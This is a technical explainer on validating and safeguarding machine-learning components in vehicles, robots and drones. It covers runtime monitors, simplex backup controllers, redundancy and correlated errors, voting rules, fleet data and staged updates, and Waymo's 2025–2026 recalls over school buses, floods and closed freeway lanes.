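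Many of the tools in the review monitor servers or business software, where an engineer can investigate an alarm an hour later. Nearly half of the studies describe monitoring that needs no correct answers during operation. This is essential in a car, which receives no later record of the pedestrians it missed. Several other studies compare predictions with correct answers that arrive later, which works for tasks such as sales forecasting.

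Adding a monitor can also weaken the component. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that fewer correct detections get through when each one has to pass a second check. If a network finds 95% of people and the monitor wrongly discards 5% of those detections, the system finds about 90%. Another interviewee objected to making the monitor alone responsible for safety. Engineers then also have to ensure that the less rigorously developed network can't disturb the monitor, for example by overwriting its memory.

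### Who responds to the alarm

A warning helps a driver only if it leaves enough time to react and stop. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking after an alarm, a car moving at 50 km/h travels 20.8 metres in that time and needs another 13.8 metres to stop, braking at 7 m/s². The alarm must therefore come at least 2.5 seconds before the car, at its original speed, would reach a person in its path.

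The monitor in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* warns the driver if the network's steering or speed output is likely to fail within the next two seconds. If the car then fails to brake for a pedestrian two seconds ahead, the warning would reduce the harm, but the driver in this example would still hit the person at about 35 km/h. SelfOracle's longest warnings come six seconds ahead, which would leave ample time, but a driver looking at a phone may need several seconds just to understand the situation.

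Drivers can respond better to alarms about fog, a dirty lens or fading daylight than to alarms about sudden hazards, because these conditions usually develop over minutes. The driver has time to slow down or take over before anybody is in danger. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van one second before impact, the driver has no time to do either, however accurate the monitor is.

People also stop responding when most alarms are false, which is known as alert fatigue. At 360 false alarms an hour, an operator would have to dismiss one every ten seconds on average and still recognise the real one, which would come about once every three hours. The review lists preventing alert fatigue as an explicit goal of only one of its studies.

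In factories, the person who receives the alarm may be too far away to help. If a robot arm is moving at 1 metre per second towards a worker half a metre away, a supervisor has half a second to read the alarm on a screen and press the stop button. To protect that worker, the alarm has to go straight to a controller that stops the arm.

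## Backup controllers, redundancy, voting and hard limits

A controller that stops a robot arm without waiting for a person is a safety channel. In their review of 90 papers, Myllyaho and colleagues describe several such mechanisms for keeping a wrong output from causing harm.

| Mechanism | Trigger | Action | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety channel | The main controller is heading for danger | A simpler controller takes over | The machine does less and may stop needlessly |
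| Duplicated component | One copy fails | Another copy continues the task | More hardware, and both copies have the same design faults |
| Voting | Every decision | Different components answer and the majority wins | Several components to develop, test and run |
| Output limit | The requested action breaks a fixed rule | The system blocks or reduces the action | The rule may block a necessary action |
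| Input limit | An input lies outside the accepted range | The system ignores the input or refuses the task | The function is unavailable for that input |

One automated car in the review has both a safety channel and an output limit. If its sensor detects a vehicle too close ahead, the safety channel overrides the main controller and slows the car. If another car is directly alongside, the output limit prevents a lane change towards it, but the main controller continues to drive.

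Output limits can also reduce protection. Suppose a manufacturer is worried about false stops and lets its emergency braking reduce the car's speed by at most 20 km/h. A false alarm at 50 km/h then slows the car to 30 km/h instead of stopping it in the road. But the car also hits a real pedestrian at 30 km/h when, without the limit, it could have stopped in time. The injury formula from the HABIT benchmark gives a 32% probability of serious injury at 30 km/h and 70% at 50 km/h.

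An input limit may switch off a function when people need it most. A braking system that rejects very dark images avoids acting on poor data, but leaves pedestrians unprotected on unlit roads.

Duplicating a component protects well against random faults, such as a broken chip, but not against a gap in the training data, because every copy shares it. *GURU* (2026) cites similar experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failure in digital control systems is software faults present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs, and voting relies on such differences. In the review's example, a robot learns to assemble small objects by watching a person, and several components vote on which movement the person made.

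### The simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha introduced the simplex architecture, a widely used design for safety channels. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers try new controllers on safety-critical machines without danger. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple verified controller, and a switch between them. The switch gives control to the simple controller when danger approaches. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes how the switch returns control to the complex controller once the machine is safe and stable.

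The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. If the simple controller can only brake, the shortest distance at which the switch can safely act is

d = vt + v²/2a + m

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes work, a the deceleration and m a safety margin. Suppose the switch checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the brakes need another 0.2 seconds, and the margin is 1 metre. At 50 km/h on a dry road, the car travels 4.2 metres before braking and 13.8 metres while braking, so the switch must act at least 19 metres from the obstacle.

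| Speed | Dry road (7 m/s²) | Wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8 m | 12 m |
| 50 km/h | 19 m | 29 m |
| 70 km/h | 34 m | 54 m |

If the switch happened only 15 metres from the obstacle, at 50 km/h on a dry road, the car would hit it at about 23 km/h. Engineers also have to allow for the worst thing the complex controller could do before the brakes take effect. If it could accelerate the car at 3 m/s² during those 0.3 seconds, the switching point would move from 19 to 21 metres.

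An early switch is safer but leaves the complex controller less freedom. If engineers have verified the simple controller only for wet roads, it takes over at 29 metres even on dry roads, and the complex controller loses 10 metres in which it might have steered around the obstacle. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this problem for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their system calculates during operation which states a backup can recover from in the current conditions, and it can switch between several backups.

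Traffic creates a similar problem. At 50 km/h, a gap of 19 metres to the vehicle ahead is 1.4 seconds, and many drivers follow more closely. A switch that treats the vehicle ahead as stationary would therefore brake in ordinary traffic. If it instead treats that vehicle as travelling at the same speed and unable to brake harder than its own car, a gap of about 5 metres is enough. That assumption fails if the vehicle ahead crashes into something and stops almost at once.

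Switching back to the complex controller needs its own threshold, set well apart from the first. If the switch handed control to the backup at 19 metres and returned it at 19.1, the car could alternate rapidly between the two controllers.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of the simplex architecture as limiting the learned controller's authority to situations in which the safety assumptions still hold. The architecture does not make the controller itself more trustworthy, and engineers have to justify the safety assumptions, including the assumption that the switch receives correct distances.

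### When both controllers use the same camera

Suppose the camera network fails to detect a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, so the complex controller doesn't brake. The switch gets its distances from the same network, so it detects nothing within 19 metres and leaves the complex controller in charge. The simple controller would have braked correctly, but it never gets control, and the car hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h.

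*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this problem. Let f₁ be the probability that an error in the main detector leads to a dangerous plan, and f₃ the probability that a fault in an earlier processing step also corrupts the safety layer. If both the earlier step and the main detector are faulty, the probability of a dangerous plan is f₁ × f₃. For example, if f₁ is 0.8 and f₃ is 0.5, the probability is 40%. It falls to zero if the safety layer works correctly and does not use the earlier step.

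Their safety layer therefore has its own detector, which groups lidar points by geometry instead of using a neural network. It reliably finds an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, it finds a half-metre-high obstacle up to 30 metres away. With the delay, margin and dry-road braking from the example above, the car could drive at up to 65 km/h and still stop in time. For a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, the detection range would be 10 metres and the safe speed 34 km/h.

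Bansal and colleagues tested the layer in the CARLA simulator by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road, so that the main system ignored a parked obstacle. Each version drove ten times in each situation.

| Version | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Main system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
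| With safety layer and lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The safety layer prevented every collision, but without lane information it stopped the car in nine of ten runs in which the obstacle posed no danger. The lane information came from the main system's neural network. Bansal and colleagues argue that the safety layer may use it because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. However, both use the same sensors, so glare could affect both at once, and the proof does not cover that case.

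It also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles don't move. The guarantee still holds for objects moving away from the car, as in motorway traffic, but not for a pedestrian crossing the road, which is the main case for emergency braking.

### How often two channels fail together

Redundancy achieves very low failure rates only if the channels rarely fail together. If two channels each miss 1 in 1,000 hazards and their failures are independent, both miss one hazard in a million. If 5% of each channel's failures are shared, both miss about 51 in a million. The shared failures account for 50 of these, so reducing the independent failures would hardly help.

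In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a conventional program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification. Most versions rarely failed, but two or more failed on the same input in 1,255 of a million tests, far more than if their failures had been independent. Programmers working separately can find the same cases difficult, and separately trained networks may also fail on the same inputs.

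In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small image classifiers and measured the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 would mean the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 would mean the networks always fail on the same images. For handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71 when both networks trained on the same images and about 0.58 when they trained on separate ones. For small photographs, the corresponding values were about 0.74 and 0.65. Changing the network's structure or its starting values made almost no difference.

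The two letter networks made highly correlated errors, even though they were trained on separate images. Each was wrong about 10% of the time, but when one was wrong, the other was wrong on the same image about 62% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this figure would have been only about 10%. The correlation was highest, close to 1, on the images where the networks were most certain. A second network therefore helps least with confident mistakes, which a monitor based on confidence scores also tends to miss.

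Gottschalk and colleagues also imitated different sensors by giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more, but the errors were still far from independent. A special training method could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

They warn that these results do not apply directly to physically different sensors, such as cameras, lidar and radar. The networks also erred far more often than a safety-critical channel should, and rare errors might be less correlated. If a correlation of 0.58 applied to two channels that each miss 1 in 1,000 hazards, they would both miss about 581 hazards in a million. The second channel would prevent only 42% of the first channel's misses, instead of the 99.9% it would prevent if their errors were independent.

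Proving that failures are independent is also difficult. To show with 95% confidence that one channel misses at most 1 in 1,000 hazards, testers need about 3,000 hazards without a miss, and to show directly that the pair misses at most 1 in a million, they need about 3 million. Testing each channel separately takes far less data, but Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that demonstrating a low enough correlation between the channels' failures takes about as much data as testing the pair directly.

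Engineers can support a claim of independence with design evidence as well as test data. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, distinguish functional diversity, where components use different kinds of input, such as radar and camera images, from design diversity, where components use different models and training data and come from different teams. In the experiments with small networks, separate training data reduced the correlation only to between 0.57 and 0.66, so design diversity alone looks like weak protection.

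This casts doubt on one of Morikawa and Matsubara's own suggestions. ISO 26262 requires no safety measures against three or more independent hardware faults that occur together, because it treats such combinations as safe. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that simultaneous errors in three differently designed ML components could be treated the same way. But if all three components miss a person in a dark coat for the same reason, their errors aren't independent.

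### False alarms and voting rules

Designers also have to choose how many channels must agree before the car brakes. Suppose each channel misses 1 in 1,000 hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 in 1,000 harmless encounters, such as passing someone waiting at the kerb. The table gives misses per million hazards and false alarms per million harmless encounters. In the columns for shared failures, 5% of each channel's errors affect all channels at once.

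| The car brakes if | Misses, independent | Misses, 5% shared | False alarms, independent | False alarms, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single channel raises an alarm | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two does | 1 | 51 | 1,999 | 1,949 |
| Both of two do | 1,999 | 1,949 | 1 | 51 |
| At least two of three do | 3 | 53 | 3 | 53 |

Accepting an alarm from either channel nearly doubles the false alarms. Since harmless encounters are far more common than real hazards, drivers would notice the extra false alarms much more often than the additional hazards caught. Requiring both channels to agree almost eliminates false alarms but nearly doubles the misses.

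With three channels, a majority vote reduces both missed detections and false alarms, which makes voting attractive despite the cost of a third component. This advantage depends on how the channels fail. If two camera networks and a radar vote, and darkness causes both networks to miss a person, the networks outvote the radar that detected the person. In that situation, a car with one camera network and a radar would be safer if it braked whenever either raised an alarm.

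### What five software architects thought

Little evidence shows which of these mechanisms companies use. For *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues interviewed five experienced software architects for about two hours each in October 2020. They first asked open questions, then presented a list of designs that the architects could accept, reject or change.

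| Design | The architects' view |
|---|---|
| Hard limits on outputs | Useful for enforcing safety rules and catching absurd results |
| Hard limits on inputs | Useful against broken data, but less so than output limits |
| Voting among different models | Well known and mostly satisfactory, but difficult and costly |
| A different model as backup | Somewhat useful if the system can recognise a wrong output |
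| An identical copy of the model as backup | Useful against problems in the computing environment, not in the model |
| A simple default output | Useful when the model gives no acceptable answer |

The architects warned against using too many hard limits. A limit may be based on a wrong assumption, and very strict limits may allow only the results that developers expected. In a braking system, a rule that rejects any "pedestrian" moving faster than 15 km/h would remove some false detections, but it would also reject a child running into the road or someone on a scooter.

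Two architects preferred a multi-armed bandit, in which several models share the work and the most successful ones gradually receive more of it. This suits a video service, which can count how often users click on its recommendations. It is a poor fit for emergency braking, because identifying the best model would take many real emergencies. Myllyaho and colleagues make a similar point about medical devices, which have to give the best result immediately.

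All five architects worked for Finnish companies, and the researchers found them through existing contacts. One had worked in the car industry, but most of the group's experience was in media, banking, telecommunications and consulting. A default output that works for a website may be dangerous in a machine. The researchers stopped after five interviews because the last ones added little, and they do not claim that the results are representative. They recorded what experienced people found useful but did not measure whether any of the designs reduced failures.

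### When stopping is dangerous

For many machines, the obvious default is to stop. In the CARLA tests, the safety layer's only response to an obstacle in the car's lane was a full stop. Whether stopping is safe depends on what happens afterward.

A car that stops on a motorway becomes an obstacle. A driver who approaches at 120 km/h, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 129 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 100 metres away, the driver hits it at about 73 km/h. Pulling over to the hard shoulder would be safer, but the backup controller then has to find the lane markings and check for other vehicles. If the car has switched to the backup because its cameras failed, it may not be able to do either. A controller that only brakes is easy to verify, but pulling over safely requires much of the perception that made the main controller hard to verify.

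A drone that switches off its motors at a height of 30 metres hits the ground at about 87 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Hovering is safer for a while, but it uses up the battery and requires a reliable estimate of height and position. A controlled landing ends the danger only if nobody is underneath. The backup controller therefore needs enough battery charge to land, and either a way to detect people or a landing area that the operator keeps clear.

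When a robot arm is holding a load, engineers have to distinguish between stopping its movement and cutting its power. If the gripper needs power to stay closed, cutting the power drops the load, perhaps on the worker the stop was meant to protect. A gripper held closed by a spring avoids this. But if the arm has trapped someone's hand against a table, holding its position keeps the hand trapped, so the worker needs a way to move the arm back.

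Myllyaho and colleagues note in their review that a safety channel usually reduces what the machine can do and may not keep it safe for long. Designers therefore have to plan who will recover the machine and how soon. The Waymo cars that stopped in floodwater in Atlanta were not yet in a safe place.

### Validation or fault tolerance?

Researchers disagree about whether these mechanisms count as validation. The 2021 review includes them in continuous validation, but the interview study, by largely the same researchers, discusses them as fault tolerance. A fault-tolerant design keeps errors from becoming failures.

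*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) classifies verification and testing as ways to find faults so that engineers can repair them, and fault tolerance as a way to keep faults that remain in the system from causing failures. A backup controller that brakes when the network misses a pedestrian prevents a collision, but it doesn't repair the network, which will miss similar pedestrians again.

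In the simplex architecture, the switch resembles validation because it checks in real conditions whether the car still has enough room to stop. The backup controller's takeover is fault tolerance. A duplicate chip that replaces a broken one is harder to describe as validation, because it doesn't check whether the car does what people need.

Morikawa and Matsubara explain that, under functional safety standards, engineers can treat an ML component as not safety-related if a sufficiently independent external mechanism detects danger and brings the system to a safe state. They must then develop that mechanism to the integrity level originally required of the ML component, and rule out common causes that could disable both. Engineers therefore have to prove the safety of the backup, its sensors and the switch instead of the network.

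Backup controllers affect how engineers should interpret a record without accidents. Suppose the backup controllers in a fleet brake 40 times in a million miles and no car hits anyone. This is a good result for fault tolerance, but validation requires engineers to examine each of the 40 interventions, just as they would examine an operator's takeovers in a supervised trial.

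## Validation after release: field data, updates and recalls

Records of such interventions make later cars safer only if the manufacturer collects them, works out what went wrong and changes the product. Engineers repeat a cycle in which they log events, select the informative ones, find the cause, change the data or code, rerun the old tests, run the new version alongside the old one without letting it control the car, release it in stages and measure again.

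### From a logged event to a new version

A car can't upload all the video it records. SMIRK's camera produces about 1.1 megabytes per image, or 39 gigabytes an hour before compression. Cars can instead save short clips around triggers, such as hard braking by the driver when the network has detected no one, or radar and camera detections that don't match. If both the network and the driver miss a person, there may be no trigger, so engineers also need clips from random moments.

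A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year and save one clip every 100 hours produce four million clips a year. A team that can label 10,000 of them has to choose one in 400. It might prefer rare situations, such as children at night, and discard near-copies. The chosen clips are useful for repairing the network, but a failure rate calculated from them would be too high.

Engineers then replay each clip on the software version the car was running. If the network missed the person, they may add similar images to the training data. If the network found the person but the tracking software discarded the result, they need to change the code.

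Either change can cause a regression, where an update breaks something that used to work. Retraining can do this because it adjusts weights that the network uses for every kind of image. Suppose the old version misses 50 of 1,000 people in the test images and the new one misses 40, because it finds 25 people the old one missed but misses 15 the old one found. If both versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the evidence of an improvement is weak. And if 12 of the 15 newly missed people are children, the update may make the car more dangerous. The team should examine every newly missed person and keep a fixed set of tests based on past failures that each new version has to pass.

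### Silent parallel operation and staged release

In shadow mode, the new version processes live images while the old one controls the brakes, and the car records every disagreement between them. If 10,000 cars do this for an hour a day, they cover 70,000 hours in a week. An old version that brakes needlessly once in 9,300 hours would make about eight false stops. If the new version would have made 30, engineers learn this from the records without exposing anyone to the extra false stops.

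Running two versions takes extra computing power. Running two versions of SMIRK's network one after the other would take up to 103 milliseconds per image, just over the system's limit. As with recorded footage, the test is fair only until the new version first decides to brake.

A staged release tests the new version while it controls the cars, starting with a small part of the fleet. Suppose an update causes one collision per 100,000 hours of driving. If a manufacturer installs it in 1% of a million cars, it will cause about 0.8 collisions on average in the first week, compared with 77 if every car receives it at once. A one-week first stage would often miss this fault. A longer stage is more likely to reveal it, but if the update also repairs a dangerous fault, the remaining cars keep that fault while they wait.

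### Measuring drift across a fleet

Between updates, engineers can measure distribution shift with the population stability index, which banks use to check credit models. It adds up the following term for each category of input:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If night images rise from 20% to 40% of the total, the population stability index is 0.2 × ln(2) + (−0.2) × ln(0.75), or about 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 indicate a minor shift and values above 0.25 a large one. The index measures only the change in the mix of images, so it can rise even if the detector works as well at night as by day and makes no more errors than before.

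Engineers can track signs of error more directly by counting disagreements between radar and camera. Suppose a fleet normally records 2,000 a week, with random variation of about 45. If a new lens triples the rate in 1% of the cars, the fleet's total rises only to 2,040, which is within that variation. But the count among the affected cars rises from 20 to 60, far more than their random variation of about 4.5. Engineers can therefore detect such problems by keeping separate counts for each lens type, city and software version.

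### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In the US, vehicles have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. A feature already kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025, which reached the fleet broadly in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so testing the two parts separately could easily have missed the problem.

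Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. That day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped school bus and passed close to students getting off. A media report about the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

That month, Waymo's engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and found the cause. The company decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. The new software prioritizes waiting for a school bus over making way for other vehicles. Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after all of them had received the update. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

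The school districts had counted more cases. The Austin school district's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo had only begun installing the fix that day, so these five cases are weak evidence that the fix itself failed.

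Atlanta's schools reported six cases of Waymo cars ignoring stopped school buses between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The August release can't have caused any that came before it, so the fault behind the recall was probably not the only cause.

A later case had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote employee in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The update described in the recall would not have prevented this, because the car relied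 on a person's wrong answer. Waymo therefore has to validate its remote assistance together with its software.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo reported the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and NHTSA has withheld the total number of incidents, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes.

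If NHTSA counted all 25 cases from the two districts, at least 20 of them came before 17 November, so at least 21 more must have followed for the majority to fall after that date. The two counts can't be compared directly, because the period after the fix was much longer. NHTSA and Waymo could both be right if violations continued through the winter and later changes stopped them, but then the fix described in the recall would have been incomplete.

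### How many violation-free encounters would show improvement

The federal documents don't include the number of stopped school buses Waymo's cars encounter. Suppose the cars illegally passed one in 500. Under the confidence formula for failure-free miles, Waymo would then need 1,500 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and 15,000 to show that it had fallen to a tenth of its earlier value.

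If one encounter in 500 led to a violation, Austin's 1.5 violations a week would imply 750 encounters a week. Two weeks without a violation would be enough to show some improvement, and 20 weeks would be enough to show a tenfold improvement. But a fix that only halved the rate would still have a 22% chance of producing two weeks without a violation, so that result would be weak evidence that the problem was solved.

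There were roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and 6 November 2026. If Austin recorded and fined violations as consistently as before, going that long without a citation would be good evidence of at least a tenfold improvement there. However, a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it, so some violations may go uncited.

The same numbers apply to silent operation, where the fault would appear as a request from the new version to move off while the old version keeps the car stopped at a bus. At a rate of one violation in 500 encounters, a silent run of 1,500 encounters would have had a 95% chance of exposing the August fault before release. The recall report gives no details of how Waymo tested that version.

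### Floods and closed lanes

Until a fix is ready, a company can narrow the operational design domain. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads for about eight hours on school days, but Waymo refused, a district spokesman told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Waymo did use such limits in 2026 for flooded roads and closed freeway lanes.

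According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the Waymo car that drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio on 20 April 2026 had detected that it might be unable to cross the water, but it only slowed down. (The report gives 40 mph as the road's speed limit, whereas the Dallas Observer gave it as the car's speed.) More training images of floods would not have corrected this decision, because the car had recognised the hazard. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads where and when the risk of flooding was high. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall. These restrictions did not prevent the later incidents in Atlanta, which led Waymo to suspend service.

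Waymo limited freeway operation, released a fix, and then had to impose limits again. The table combines NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Events | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Limits freeway driving until it has better information about closures |
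| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes | Limits freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | None listed | Installs new software and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars enter closed lanes | Narrows the permitted conditions on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes | Adds limits on 10 and 11 November, then stops all driverless freeway trips |

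The June software was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them more weight relative to other hazards and make the car slow down when it might be in one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the autumn events, and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* adds the dates of the new limits. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo filed a further recall for 4,488 vehicles on 19 November. Waymo had no final remedy yet and reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

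A limit on the operational design domain works only if the company or the car can tell where the limit lies. A map reliably shows whether a road is a freeway, but it may not show a lane that a crew closed an hour ago, and weather forecasts can't identify every street that will flood. In both cases Waymo first tried a narrow limit, which kept more of the service running, and replaced it with a much broader one after further incidents. Stopping all freeway trips means the car doesn't have to recognise closed lanes there, but it doesn't improve the car's ability to recognise them on other roads.

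The freeway events also violate the confidence formula's assumption that events are independent. Of the 24 events in the table, 15 happened on just three days, when several cars encountered similar closures.

Waymo's other recall of 19 November needed no such limit, because the fix was already installed. In May, a car correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. Like the Tempe software, the car's software did not retain information it still needed. The fixed set of tests for future versions should include this event.

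### Updates for robots and industrial machines

There is much less public evidence about robots and industrial machines than about cars. The United States has no recall reports for factory robots like those that give dates, causes and remedies for cars. In the review by Myllyaho and colleagues, only one of 12 industrial systems had any continuous validation. Figures are missing on how often updates to learned components cause regressions in factories and how many manufacturers run new versions silently first.

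Factories also have practical reasons to update less often than a taxi fleet. Waymo owns its cars and can update them all within days. A robot arm may come from one company, its camera from another, and its safety assessment from the integrator who installed both. If the camera supplier retrains its network, somebody has to check again at each factory that the arm stops in time with the lighting, work clothes and layout there. If each check takes half a day, 200 customers require 100 working days, besides the lost production. Customers may therefore keep different versions for years, which makes the supplier's field data harder to interpret.

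The EU's Machinery Regulation should make some of this history easier for investigators to trace. Machines will have to log the versions of safety software installed after sale and keep each record for five years after the upload, but the regulation doesn't make these logs public. A company that makes a change the manufacturer didn't plan can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and requires significant new protective measures.

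### Reporting, updates and recalls under the law

In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve new systems or software updates in advance. It relies on what companies must do after release. Its Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025, requires companies to report within five days any serious crash involving automated driving, or driver assistance that controls both steering and speed. For example, Waymo filed a report on 28 January 2026 after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January, according to NHTSA.

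The order covers crashes, so it does not require reports of vehicles that pass a school bus without hitting anyone. Bus cameras, journalists and school districts revealed many of those cases. The order also does not cover emergency braking without a crash, although manufacturers have to report claims of death or injury under separate rules.

A manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a remedy. This is legally a recall, even if the car never returns to a workshop. Waymo favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that companies can update over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The school-bus case supports keeping the procedure, because the filing made public a cause and a completion date that NHTSA could compare with later incidents.

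States have their own powers. California can restrict the operation of driverless cars, and its police may now cite the company that owns one for a traffic violation (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). These citations record dangerous behaviour even when it causes no crash.

In the EU, manufacturers must correct dangerous vehicles after sale and inform the authorities. Manufacturers of fully automated vehicles must also report on the vehicles' safety in service. Outside the vehicle rules, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents.

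UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the EU but not in the US, covers software updates. It requires a manufacturer to have an approved process for managing updates and to assess whether each one affects a function that an authority has approved. Changing the pedestrian detector, unlike changing the radio's menu, might require an extension of the approval before release. If an installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. UN negotiators have also prepared a regulation for automated driving that would require monitoring and reporting in service.

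Waymo began installing its school-bus fix six days after deciding to release it. An approval step could delay such a fix, but it could also delay a harmful update like the August release. An authority probably would not have found the August fault by itself, because it would have relied largely on the manufacturer's tests.

### Components that keep learning in use

Manufacturers generally freeze safety-related ML components, keeping their weights fixed until the next tested release. A component that learns in use changes without such testing. If a million cars each learn from their own trips, there are soon a million versions, and the test results don't apply exactly to any of them. After a crash, engineers would also need to recover the weights the car was using at the time.

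The car also has no reliable source of correct answers to learn from. Suppose it raises its detection threshold by 0.01 whenever the driver overrides a stop by pressing the accelerator. Twenty overrides at harmless shadows would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. The car would make fewer unnecessary stops, but with the hypothetical detector in the earlier threshold example, the share of pedestrians it misses would rise from 5% to 12%. Training on recent images can also make a network perform worse on the kinds of images it learned from earlier, so a car that adapted to an empty country road might get worse at recognising people in a city.

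Engineers can permit learning within tested bounds. For example, a threshold might vary only between 0.48 and 0.52, with tests at several values in that range. This method works for a single number, but engineers can't test every combination of millions of weights.

The Machinery Regulation allows machines with self-evolving behaviour only if they stay within their defined task and movement space, record data about safety-related decisions, and can be corrected by people at any time. Changes can also be agreed in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for specified updates together with a medical device, and the manufacturer can later make those updates without a new application if it follows the plan's test methods. A similar plan for a braking system might allow retraining on new images of children if the miss rate did not rise for any group.
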